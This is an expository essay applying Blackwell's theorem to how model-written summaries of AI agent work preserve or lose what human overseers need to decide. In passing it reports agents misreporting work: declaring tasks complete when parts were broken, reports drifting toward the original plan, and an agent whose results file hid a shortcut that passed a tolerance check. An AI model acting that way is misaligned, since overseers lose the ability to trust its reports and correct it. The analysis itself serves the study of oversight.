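# When a compressed AI-written report preserves what an overseer needs to decide

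## An overseer's report treated as an experiment

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task through its own actions, such as opening files, editing code or running commands. The overseer is the person who answers for the result and decides whether to accept the work, send it back for repair or stop it. The overseer could in principle decide from the record, which is everything available about the work, including logs, files, transcripts and test results, but mostly reads a report, a shorter text that a model has written from the record. Often the same model did the work.

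Any shortening discards information, most of which nobody needs. The hard part is telling whether any of it would have changed the decision. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell gave statisticians a precise way to ask this by working out how to compare two sources of information by the decisions they support. His theory applies directly here because a report is one source of information made from another.

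### Why the decision rests on the report

Coding agents give the clearest picture because their records survive. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions of developers working with such agents. The median session ran to 59 actions, and the median closing message contained four claims. The developer comes back to that message, perhaps glances at the changed lines, and moves on. Formal review provides little more information. When an agent submits a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code), the reviewer normally sees the changed lines and the agent's own description of them. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) point out that the reviewer doesn't see the history of what the agent read, tried and abandoned, and that most pull requests from agents get no review at all.

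The record is usually too long to read. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and checking their steps would have meant reading a log of 7,230 words. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) felt they had to reread all the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

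*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 69% agreed line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write, while only 20% logged or audited the agents' actions. The sample came from LinkedIn posts, referrals and a paid survey panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that people would struggle to review everything agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every employee hour, and that even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation,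 using a different counting method.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of it. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training AI systems. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Overseers can run short of time while they still have the skills they need, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that the shortage of time is coming first. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

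The best-known proposals for scalable oversight all reduce what the human has to judge. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and the human assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling together, since both split a judgement that is too hard for a person into simpler ones that a person can supervise. Under such schemes, much of what the human sees is model-written text about the work, short enough for a person to read. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production, so for now overseers rely mostly on ordinary reports.

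### From state to decision

Four things follow one another:

state → record → report → decision

The state is the fact about the world that the right decision depends on. The overseer never observes it directly. The agent's work leaves a record whose contents depend on the state. A model writes a report from that record, and the overseer reads the report and acts.

Suppose an agent has just changed some software that an organisation runs. The work is in one of three states: fine, fixable (it has a fault that somebody can repair without much harm done) or dangerous. Before reading anything, the overseer has prior probabilities of 0.7 for fine, 0.2 for fixable and 0.1 for dangerous. These might come from experience, if about seventy of the last hundred comparable tasks turned out fine.

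In statistics, an experiment is a table of probabilities with a row for each state and a column for each signal the reader might receive. Each entry gives the probability of that signal in that state, so every row adds up to one. Records and reports are both experiments in this sense, because some of them are more likely when the work is dangerous than when it is fine.

For simplicity, let the record settle the matter: anyone who read all of it would know which of the three states holds. Two reports are on offer. Report A tells the overseer only whether there is any problem, and Report B only whether there is danger. As experiments they look like this:

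| State | A: "no problem" | A: "problem" | B: "no danger" | B: "danger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The entries are all zeros and ones because what each report says is accurate. If the model that wrote Report B overlooked one danger in ten, the bottom row would be 0.1 and 0.9.

On receiving a signal, the overseer revises the prior by Bayes' rule. The revised probabilities are the posterior:

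$$P(\text{state}\mid\text{signal})=\frac{P(\text{state})\,P(\text{signal}\mid\text{state})}{P(\text{signal})}$$

Report A gives the signal "problem" whenever the work is fixable or dangerous, so the signal's total probability is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The posterior probability is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, for fixable and one third for dangerous. The overseer now knows that the work is not fine and thinks danger is more than three times as likely as before, but still cannot tell whether the work is fixable or dangerous.

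A garbling is a signal that someone produces from another signal alone, possibly with some randomness, and without any further look at the state. Report A is a garbling of the record: the writer looks up the state in the record, writes "no problem" if it is fine, and writes "problem" in either of the other cases. A second table $G$, with a row for each possible record and a column for each possible report, describes what the writer does. The report's own table follows from it:

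$$P(\text{report}\mid\text{state})=\sum_{\text{records}}P(\text{record}\mid\text{state})\;G(\text{report}\mid\text{record})$$

In practice, the condition that the writer take no further look at the state can fail. A model that reruns the tests while writing its report gathers new evidence, which may appear in the report but not in the old record. An agent describing its own work may also draw on material that no log kept. In both cases, we should count the extra material as part of the record before comparing the report with it. An ideal reader can then never do better with the report than with the record, since anyone holding the record could write the report and act on it. Blackwell's theorem supplies the converse and extends this result to a general ranking of experiments.

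A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a prior over the states, and a loss for each action in each state. The overseer in the example faces two decision problems about the same piece of work. Decision 1 is whether to approve the work or send it back. Approving work with any problem has a loss of 4, and sending back fine work has a loss of 1. Decision 2 is whether to let the agent continue or stop it. Continuing when the work is dangerous has a loss of 10, and stopping when it is not dangerous has a loss of 1. Every other combination has a loss of 0.

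| State | Approve | Send back | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixable | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The losses are in arbitrary units, which can be thought of as days of someone's time. For each action, an ideal reader multiplies the loss in each state by that state's posterior probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the smaller total.

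The least realistic part of this set-up is that the record settles every question. Real records leave doubt. A passing test does not establish that code is correct, as Estes and colleagues stress, and the agent may have written the test itself. Assuming a perfect record is still useful, because every mistake in the example must then arise in writing or reading the report.

### Three ways a report can fail

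An overseer who makes a bad decision after reading a report may have lacked information, misread the report, or trusted a report that its writer had distorted. It is useful to know which, because more detail fixes a lack of information but can make misreading worse, and it does little good when it comes from the same unreliable writer.

Passi and Singh observed a case in a computational biology laboratory in which an agent's results file did not show a shortcut the agent had taken. The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, and it asked the agent to compare how fast the flies moved in the two conditions. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the numbers fell within the permitted tolerance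 and the task counted as passed until the researchers reviewed the agent's steps. Reading the results file more carefully would not have exposed the shortcut, because a sound run could have produced a similar file. The omission did not matter to someone who wanted only the averages, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next batch of flies needed to know about the shortcut.

Information losses of this kind raise some questions that have exact answers. Is one report better than another whatever the overseer has to decide? If not, how much worse does each make the decision at hand, and can a single number summarise the loss over all decisions? We need measurements to learn what language models tend to drop when they compress, and how the losses build up when one model summarises another's summary.

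Overseers can also misread a report that contains the information they need. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they read a list of the agent's steps with summaries in between. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Overseers also skip close review of some actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file, without close review.

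Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem grows over time, because people who delegate their reasoning lose the understanding they would need to challenge the result but keep the formal power to approve it. They support this mainly by argument rather than measurement. In the example, the table of probabilities is sound, but a tired reader can make mistakes in going from signal to action that an ideal reader would not. It is therefore an open question when a shorter report helps a reader with limited attention, even though the cut could never help an ideal reader. It is also unclear whether readers can tell when a short report has misled them.

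Finally, the writer may have a stake in the verdict, or may write as if it did. In the same survey, 41% of developers said they often met agents that declared a task complete when parts were missing or broken. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports drifted towards the agent's original plan in the sessions where the work had departed from it. They add that this does not show intent, but the drift can do harm without it. Suppose the writer of Report A puts "no problem" in half of the dangerous cases. The signal "no problem" now has probability 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75, and the chance of danger behind it is 0.05/0.75, about 7%. A reader who takes the report at face value puts that chance at zero, while a calibrated reader, who knows how often the report omits or misstates things, puts it at 7%. The calibrated reader's only problem is again a shortage of information, because the report is now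 a poorer experiment.

When the writer has a stake in the overseer's decision, the report's usefulness depends largely on whether the overseer can learn the writer's habits, and whether those habits stay the same once the writer needs the overseer's approval to succeed. The same questions arise at every layer in schemes that put several layers of model-written text between the work and the human.

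## When one report is better than another for every decision

An overseer who picks a style of report usually has several decisions ahead, such as whether to approve this piece of work, let the agent continue or trust it with the next task. Blackwell's theorem gives an exact condition for one style to be at least as good as another for every decision, including those nobody has thought of yet. Checking the condition doesn't require listing any decisions.

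### The theorem

Take two experiments about the same finite list of states. Write $P$ for the table of one and $Q$ for the table of the other. According to the theorem, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. $Q$ is a garbling of $P$. There is a table $G$, whose rows each add up to one, such that $Q = PG$.
2. In every decision problem, an ideal reader's expected loss with $P$ is no larger than with $Q$.
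3. The posteriors from $P$ are at least as spread out as those from $Q$. For every convex function $\varphi$ of the posterior probabilities, the average of $\varphi$ over the signals of $P$ is at least as large as its average over the signals of $Q$.

When they hold, $P$ is above $Q$ in the Blackwell order.

In the running example, someone who reads the whole record always ends up certain of one state. Someone who reads Report A becomes certain only when the work is fine, and otherwise assigns probability two thirds to fixable and one third to dangerous. That mixed belief is the average of the two certainties the record would have produced, weighted by how often each occurs. Both sets of beliefs average out to the prior, but those from Report A are less spread out around it. A convex function's value at an average never exceeds the average of its values, so its average over the beliefs from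 the full record is at least as high as its average over those from Report A.

Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman proposed comparing experiments by the losses a statistician could attain with them. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a garbling is never better by this standard, and proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then extended the converse to any finite number of states, for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed the restriction on outcomes.

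### Why the conditions are equivalent

Suppose $Q = PG$, and think of $P$ as the record and $Q$ as the report. Write $\omega$ for the state, $x$ for the record and $r$ for the report. Let $d(a\mid r)$ be the probability that a reader of report $r$ takes action $a$ under the best rule available. Anyone who holds the record can imitate this reader by drawing a report from row $x$ of $G$ and then acting on it. The imitator's rule is

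$$d^*(a\mid x)=\sum_r G(r\mid x)\,d(a\mid r).$$

In state $\omega$, the imitator takes action $a$ with probability

$$\sum_x P(x\mid\omega)\,d^*(a\mid x)=\sum_r\Big(\sum_x P(x\mid\omega)\,G(r\mid x)\Big)d(a\mid r)=\sum_r Q(r\mid\omega)\,d(a\mid r),$$

and the last expression is the probability that the reader of the report takes it. Expected loss depends on a decision rule only through these probabilities, because it equals $\sum_\omega p(\omega)\sum_a L(a,\omega)\Pr(a\mid\omega)$, where $p$ is the prior and $L$ the loss. The imitator therefore has the same expected loss as the reader of the report, whatever the prior and the losses. The best use of the record is at least as good as imitation, so the record is at least as good as the report.

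The posteriors lead to the same result. The posterior after a report is an average of the posteriors after the records that could have led to it, so the average of any convex function of the posterior is no larger across reports than across records. For any fixed action, expected loss is a straight-line function of the reader's belief. The loss from the best action is the lowest of these lines at each belief, so it is concave, and spreading beliefs out cannot raise it on average. Börgers (2023) writes out each step in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*.

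It is harder to show that a report which is no better in any decision problem must be a garbling. The quickest argument follows a short proof by de Oliveira (2018), in *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*, which Demuynck (2026), in *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem*, sets out step by step. Suppose no $G$ turns $P$ into $Q$. Collect all the tables $PM$ that someone could make from $P$ by choosing some $M$ with as many columns as $Q$. This collection is closed and bounded. It is also convex, because tossing a coin between two ways of rewriting a signal is itself a way of rewriting it. $Q$ lies outside the collection, so a flat boundary separates the two. In other words, there are numbers $u(r,\omega)$, one for each signal and state, such that for every $M$

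$$\sum_{r,\omega}u(r,\omega)\,Q(r\mid\omega)\;>\;\sum_{r,\omega}u(r,\omega)\,(PM)(r\mid\omega).$$

Suppose the reader has one action for each signal of $Q$, and let $u(r,\omega)$ be the payoff (the loss with its sign reversed) from action $r$ in state $\omega$. If all states are equally likely, the left side of the inequality is proportional to the expected payoff of a reader of $Q$ who takes the action corresponding to each signal. The right side is proportional, by the same factor, to the expected payoff of a reader of $P$ who uses decision rule $M$. Since the inequality holds for every $M$, no rule gives the reader of $P$ as high an expected payoff. Therefore, whenever $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$, $Q$ is strictly better for some decision problem.

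The same result holds for any prior that leaves every state possible, because we can divide each $u(r,\omega)$ by $p(\omega)$. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* gives a similar version in which only the payoffs vary, while the prior and the set of actions stay fixed. An overseer therefore can't make two unranked reports comparable by settling on the prior of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, because some table of losses will still favour each report at that prior.

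### Why most reports have no ranking

In the running example the record reveals the state, so its table is the identity matrix $I$. The tables of the two reports are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with rows for fine, fixable and dangerous. Since $A = IA$ and $B = IB$, both are garblings of the record, and each report's own table serves as $G$. To get from $A$ to $B$ we would need a two-by-two table $M$ with

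$$AM=\begin{pmatrix}m_{11}&m_{12}\\m_{21}&m_{22}\\m_{21}&m_{22}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last two rows of $AM$ are equal for every $M$, but the last two rows of $B$ differ, so no such $M$ exists. Report A merges fixable with dangerous, and no later processing can separate them. Similarly, the first two rows of $BM$ are always equal, but the first two rows of $A$ differ, so neither report is a garbling of the other. Report A contains all the information needed for Decision 1, and Report B contains all the information needed for Decision 2. An overseer who received both could recover the state exactly.

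Two reports can be unranked even if there are only two states. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that fits summarisers well. Suppose Report C never misses a danger but raises a false alarm on one safe piece of work in ten, while Report D never raises a false alarm but misses one danger in ten. The work is certainly safe if Report C contains no alarm, and certainly dangerous if Report D contains one. Neither report can be a garbling of the other, because each can give a certainty that the other can't. A garbling's posteriors are averages of the original ones, and an average is certain only if every posterior in it is. The choice between C and D therefore has to depend on how harmful false alarms and misses are.

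With more states, rankings become rarer still. A report that either raises an alarm or doesn't is fully described by its probability of an alarm in each state, so three states require three numbers. The garblings of such a report come from a two-by-two table with only two free numbers, so they form a flat sheet inside the three-dimensional cube of possible reports, and almost every report lies off that sheet. With ten states, the sheet would still be two-dimensional, but the space of possible reports would have ten dimensions. Garblings are similarly rare whenever a report has fewer possible signals than there are states.

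Blackwell closed his 1951 paper with an example of this. Take a report whose alarm probabilities are 0 for fine work, 0.5 for fixable work and 1 for dangerous work. In any two-signal garbling of it, the middle probability must be exactly halfway between the outer two. A report with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 is therefore a garbling, but one with 0.1, 0.49 and 0.9 is not, although it looks just as noisy. By the theorem, this last report must beat the original for some decision. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and the reader must choose between an action that always has a loss of 0.5 and another that has a loss of 1.5 if the work is fixable and 0 otherwise. The original report is useless for this choice, since every rule based on it has an expected loss of 0.5. With the 0.1, 0.49, 0.9 report, the reader can take the second action after an alarm and the first otherwise, which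 reduces the expected loss to about 0.497. The decision problem is artificial and the gain tiny, but they show that the original is not better for every decision. For this reason, a yes-or-no ranking is often too strict to be useful. Deficiency, which measures how nearly one report can reproduce another, is meant to relax it.

When both tables are known, a computer can check whether one is a garbling of the other. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes a short program that searches for the best $G$. In its example, the program finds a $G$ that turns a three-signal experiment into a two-signal garbling of it with practically no error, but in the other direction the best $G$ has an error of 0.144. Nobody can write down the full table for a real coding agent's log. For real reports, the theorem is mostly useful as a warning that if two formats each keep a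 distinction the other drops, neither is better for every decision.

### What a shorter report must keep

A report can be shorter than the record and still be sufficient, meaning that its compression loss (the value of the record minus the value of the report) is zero for every decision about the stated states. By the theorem, a report is sufficient exactly when the record is also a garbling of the report, so that someone with only the report could generate a fake record with the right probabilities in every state.

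Likelihoods make sufficiency easier to recognise. The likelihood of a record in a state is the probability of that record if the state holds. Blackwell showed that a reader can replace each record with the list of its likelihoods, rescaled to add up to one, without making any decision worse. Rescaling keeps only the ratios between the likelihoods, so a report can merge records that have the same ratios without losing anything the reader needs to decide. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the textbook version, in which a summary is sufficient if the probability of the full data, given the summary, is the same in every state.

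Suppose the record consists of ten test results. If the code is sound, each test fails with probability 0.1, and if it is faulty, each fails with probability 0.4, independently of the others. For a particular sequence of results with $k$ failures,

$$\frac{P(\text{results}\mid\text{faulty})}{P(\text{results}\mid\text{sound})}=\left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^{10-k}.$$

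The ratio depends on how many tests failed but not on which ones, so the number of failures is sufficient. To confirm this, we can build the fake record from a report of three failures by randomly picking one of the 120 possible arrangements of three failures among ten tests. The result has the same distribution as the real record whether the code is sound or faulty.

The report can be shortened further, to "passed" for fewer than three failures and "failed" for three or more. The prior probability that the code is faulty is 0.3, the combined probability of fixable and dangerous work in the running example.

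| Failures | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault, from the count | Chance of a fault, from the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 4% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 21% | 7% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 62% | 84% |
| 4 | 22 | 91% | 84% |
| 5 | 135 | 98% | 84% |

The pass mark is not sufficient because it merges records with very different ratios, and this can lead the overseer to the wrong decision. In Decision 1, approving has an expected loss of four times the chance of a fault, and sending back has an expected loss of one minus that chance, so the overseer should approve only if the chance of a fault is below 20%. After exactly two failures, which happens about 17% of the time, the reader of the count sends the work back and the reader of the pass mark approves it. This is a decision flip, meaning that the reader of the report decides differently from the reader of the record.

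A pass mark at two failures would have served this decision as well as the count. But if only one piece of work in ten were faulty, the right mark would be three. Every choice between approving and sending back has a suitable mark, which depends on the prior and the losses. Whoever writes the report has to know both to set the mark correctly, whereas reporting the count works for every such choice.

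The number of failed tests is sufficient only because the tests are independent and equally informative. If two tests exercise the same function, or one fails far more often on faulty code than the rest, it matters which tests failed, so the report has to name them.

### Nothing lost, relative to which states?

So far the overseer has only asked whether the code is sound or faulty. Suppose the agent made a series of edits and ran one test after each, and the overseer now wants to know when the fault began, to decide which earlier versions to withdraw. "Faulty" now covers two states. In one, the fault was there from the start, and each test fails with probability 0.4. In the other, the fault arrived after the fifth test, so the first five tests each fail with probability 0.1 and the last five with probability 0.4. If there is a fault, the two starting points are equally likely.

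Suppose the report gives only a count of three failures. A reader who knows there is a fault then puts the chance that it arrived late at 56%. A reader of the record can also see which tests failed. If all three failures are among the last five tests, the late state is more likely by a factor of $(0.9/0.6)^5$, or about 7.6, and the chance that the fault arrived late is 88%. If all three are among the first five, the chance is 3%. The count was all a reader needed to decide whether the code had a fault, but a reader who relies on it to decide which versions to withdraw can be badly misled.

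Giving two counts, one for each half, would make the report sufficient for this new list of states, but not for a longer list in which the fault can begin just before any one of the ten tests. The likelihood that it began just before test $t$, divided by the likelihood that it began one test later, depends only on the result of test $t$. This ratio is 4 if the test failed and 2/3 if it passed. A sufficient report must preserve all these ratios, and a reader could use them to work out every result in order, so the report can no longer omit any result or its position without losing information about when the fault began.

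"Nothing lost" therefore always refers to a list of states that someone wrote down. A summariser that preserves everything relevant to today's list can still drop information needed to answer a later question. This problem arose in the design of *Argus*, a system of agents that pursues research projects over days. According to *Argus* (2026), compacting a long-running agent's transcript may remove the evidence that motivated a change of objective before anybody proposes the change. If only the final product survives, nobody can cite the failed attempts as evidence that the original objective was out of reach. A summary of progress towards that objective could be accurate and complete and still omit those attempts.

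A ranking between two reports can also fail to hold when the possible states are described in more detail. Rauh and colleagues construct two signals about three states, which we can read as dangerous work and two kinds of safe work. If the question is only whether the work is dangerous, the two signals have identical tables. One of them also carries some information about which kind of safe work it is, and the other carries none. The signal with the extra information is still worse for some decisions. In one problem, one action scores 1 if the work is safe in the first way, another scores 1 if it is dangerous, and neither scores anything if it is safe in the second way. The signal with the extra information averages 3/8 and the other averages 1/2, because the extra information mostly helps to recognise the second kind of safe work, where neither action scores, and the signal is worse at picking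 out the first kind. Adding a little noise to the other signal makes it strictly worse on the question of danger alone, but it still does better in this three-state problem.

Pruss (2025) includes this dependence in the definition by comparing experiments relative to a chosen set of questions. An overseer could do the same by writing down the questions a report should answer before deciding whether it is good enough.

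### When the record does not win

The easy half of the theorem guarantees that the record is at least as good as any report written from it. This assumes that the writer used nothing but the record, and that the reader can read without time or effort, knows the tables of probabilities, updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. Each of these assumptions can fail when a person reads what a model wrote.

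A summariser can add information from its training that the log doesn't contain. Suppose the log shows that the agent installed a certain version of a library, and the summariser's training data included the fact that this version has a security hole. Its report can warn about the hole, and an overseer who had never heard of it will decide better with the report than with the log. The theorem still holds if we count the information from training as part of the record, just as we would count the new results when a writer reruns tests, but the overseer never had access to that larger record. The same reasoning applies when several models contribute. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that any aggregate of several language-model agents' private information is a garbling of all that information pooled together. A vote among the agents may therefore improve on each agent's own information,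 but never on the pooled information.

More information can also hurt a reader who does not update by Bayes' rule. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies readers who find the correct posterior and then distort it in a way that does not depend on the signal that produced it. Among these readers, only the undistorted Bayesian is sure never to lose from better information and to gain from it in at least one decision. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) concludes that, for every non-Bayesian rule in another broad family, the more informative experiment is worse in some decision problem.

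An accurate report can increase the expected loss of an overseer who has the common habit of treating small chances as zero. For example, suppose an overseer does this with any chance of danger below 10%. The prior chance is 10%, continuing dangerous work has a loss of 50 instead of the 10 in Decision 2, and stopping safe work still has a loss of 1. With no report, the overseer stops, and the expected loss is 0.9. An accurate report would move the chance of danger to 5% or 15%, equally often. At 15%, the overseer stops, and the expected loss is 0.85. At 5%, the overseer treats the chance as zero and continues, and the expected loss is 2.5. The average is about 1.7, nearly twice the loss with no report. An ideal reader would stop in both cases.

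The reader may also not know how several sources relate to each other. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) describe a health agency that knows how often Covid and flu each cause a cough, and how often each causes a fever, but not how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating a Covid patient has a payoff of 30, and treating a flu patient has a payoff of −20. A rule based on coughs alone guarantees an average payoff of 8.5, one based on fever alone guarantees 6.5, and no rule that uses both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5. Whenever there are two states and two actions, using only the single best source gives the best guarantee. An overseer with two reports from similar models is in much the same position if they can't tell how often both reports contain the same mistake.

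Alex Flint, writing on the Alignment Forum, explored the Blackwell order as a formal account of knowledge, partly hoping to establish what an AI system knows without trusting its answers. Paxton builds on this idea, arguing that a system whose picture of the world is a garbling of reality will make suboptimal decisions for any objective. That claim is too strong, since Report A is a garbling of the record but supports as good a choice in Decision 1 as the full record does. The order also ranks a log above every summary written from it, even if nobody can work out what the log means, so it describes what someone could learn from a text better than what they know after reading it.

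*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing experiments for readers who may use only certain decision rules. In the ten-test example, suppose an overseer who faces Decision 1, with the 0.3 prior of a fault, can read only the last line of what they receive. In the raw log, that line is the result of one test. The chance of a fault is 63% if the test failed and 22% if it passed. Both are above the 20% limit for approval, so the overseer sends everything back, as they would without the log, and has an expected loss of 0.7. If the only line is instead the number of failures, the overseer approves the work after zero or one failure, and the expected loss falls to 0.24.

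## What a report is worth for one particular decision

Most reports can't be ranked in an order that holds for every decision. But an overseer who knows which decision comes next can measure each report's value by how much it lowers the expected loss of that decision. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces this idea from Blackwell's comparison of experiments through the statistician Morris DeGroot, who extended it to arbitrary loss functions.

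### The formulas

As before, $p$ is the prior, $L$ the loss and $Q$ the report's table. With no report, an ideal reader has to choose one action for all cases, and the best choice has an expected loss of

$$\ell_0=\min_a\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,L(a,\omega).$$

With a report, the reader can choose a different action after each signal $r$, so the expected loss is

$$\ell(Q)=\sum_r\,\min_a\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,Q(r\mid\omega)\,L(a,\omega).$$

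The value of the report is $V(Q)=\ell_0-\ell(Q)$. It is never negative, because the reader can always ignore the report. The same formula gives the value of the record, whose table is $P$, and the compression loss is the difference between the two:

$$V(P)-V(Q)=\ell(Q)-\ell(P).$$

The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines the value of a signal in the same way, with payoffs in place of losses, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same subtraction to judge explanations of AI predictions. All these definitions assume an ideal reader. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the value is therefore an upper limit on what a real person gains from the signal.

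### Both decisions worked through

Without a report in Decision 1, approving has an expected loss of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and sending back has one of 0.7, so the overseer sends everything back. Report A removes the 0.7 loss, because the overseer can approve after "no problem" and send back after "problem". After Report B's "danger", the overseer sends the work back and loses nothing. Its "no danger" signal covers all the fine and fixable work. Approving all of that work adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 to the expected loss and sending it all back adds 0.7, so the overseer still sends everything back, as with no report.

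In Decision 2, without a report, continuing has an expected loss of 10 × 0.1 = 1 and stopping has an expected loss of 0.9, so the overseer stops. Report B reduces the expected loss to 0. With Report A, the overseer continues after "no problem" and loses nothing. After "problem", continuing would add 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the expected loss, while stopping adds 0.2 because work with a fixable problem could safely have continued.

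| | Expected loss, Decision 1 | Value, Decision 1 | Expected loss, Decision 2 | Value, Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Record | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Report A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Report B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Report B has the same text in both decisions, but it is worthless in Decision 1 and perfect in Decision 2. In Decision 1, "no danger" raises the overseer's probability that the work is fine from 70% to 78%. But approval only makes sense above 80%, so the report never changes the overseer's action and has no value. If the loss from approving faulty work were 3 instead of 4, the overseer would approve after "no danger", and Report B would be worth 0.1.

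The compression loss comes entirely from decision flips. With Report A in Decision 2, the overseer stops fixable work in 20% of cases when a reader of the record would have let it continue. Each of these flips has a loss of 1, so the compression loss is 0.2. The number of flips alone can be a poor guide to the loss. In the ten-test example, the pass mark flips about 17% of decisions, but its expected loss is only 0.01 higher than the failure count's, because every flip happens close to the 20% limit, where the two actions are almost equally good. If the writer of Report B overlooked one danger in ten, Decision 2 would flip in only 1% of cases, but each flip would have a loss of 10, for a compression loss of 0.1.

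### When a report loses nothing

Suppose a reader of record $x$ takes action $a$, and let $c(a,x)$ be the extra expected loss compared with the best action for that record. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The reader of a report has to choose one action for all the records that could have led to it, so the compression loss is

$$\sum_r\,\min_a\sum_x \Pr(x)\,G(r\mid x)\,c(a,x),$$

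where $G$ is again the writer's table. No term is negative, so the total is zero only if every signal has some action whose extra loss is zero for all the records behind it. In other words, a report loses nothing for a decision exactly when no signal pools records that have no optimal action in common.

In Decision 1, the best action for both fixable and dangerous work is to send it back, so Report A can safely pool them. Report B is unsafe for this decision because it pools fine work with fixable work, and the two call for different actions. Pooling is safe only if all the records in the pool share a best action, and checking them in pairs isn't enough. Suppose the best actions are approve or delay for one record, delay or reject for another, and approve or reject for a third. Any two of these records share a best action, but no single action is best for all three.

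The condition suggests a very short report that names only the best action, so that all records with the same best action get the same report. For a choice between two actions, the report is then a single word, however long the record. Economists know this result from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's work on persuasion. *Access to Population-Level Signaling as a Source of Inequality* (2018) gives the argument for a school that sends a university signals about its students. Whatever signals the school uses, it could instead work out whether the university would accept or reject each student and send only "accept" or "reject", and both sides would do just as well as before. Report A is already such a recommendation for Decision 1, since "no problem" amounts to "approve".

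### When a recommendation is not enough

This result requires the writer to know the overseer's losses. In the running example, the record settles the state, so anyone who dislikes both mistakes in Decision 1 would want the same recommendation. Losses matter when the record leaves doubt. In the ten-test example, with a loss of 4 for approving faulty code, the writer should recommend approval after zero or one failure. Suppose the code will run a payroll, and the overseer's real loss from approving a fault is 40. The count of failures is still worth 0.17 to this overseer, who would approve only if every test passed. But the recommendation is worth nothing, because code recommended for approval has a 2.6% chance of a fault, just above the 2.4% this overseer can accept. An ideal reader would therefore send the code back whatever the report recommended. An overseer who obeys the recommendation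 has an expected loss of 0.74, higher than the 0.7 from having no report.

Readers of the same report can have different losses. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients.

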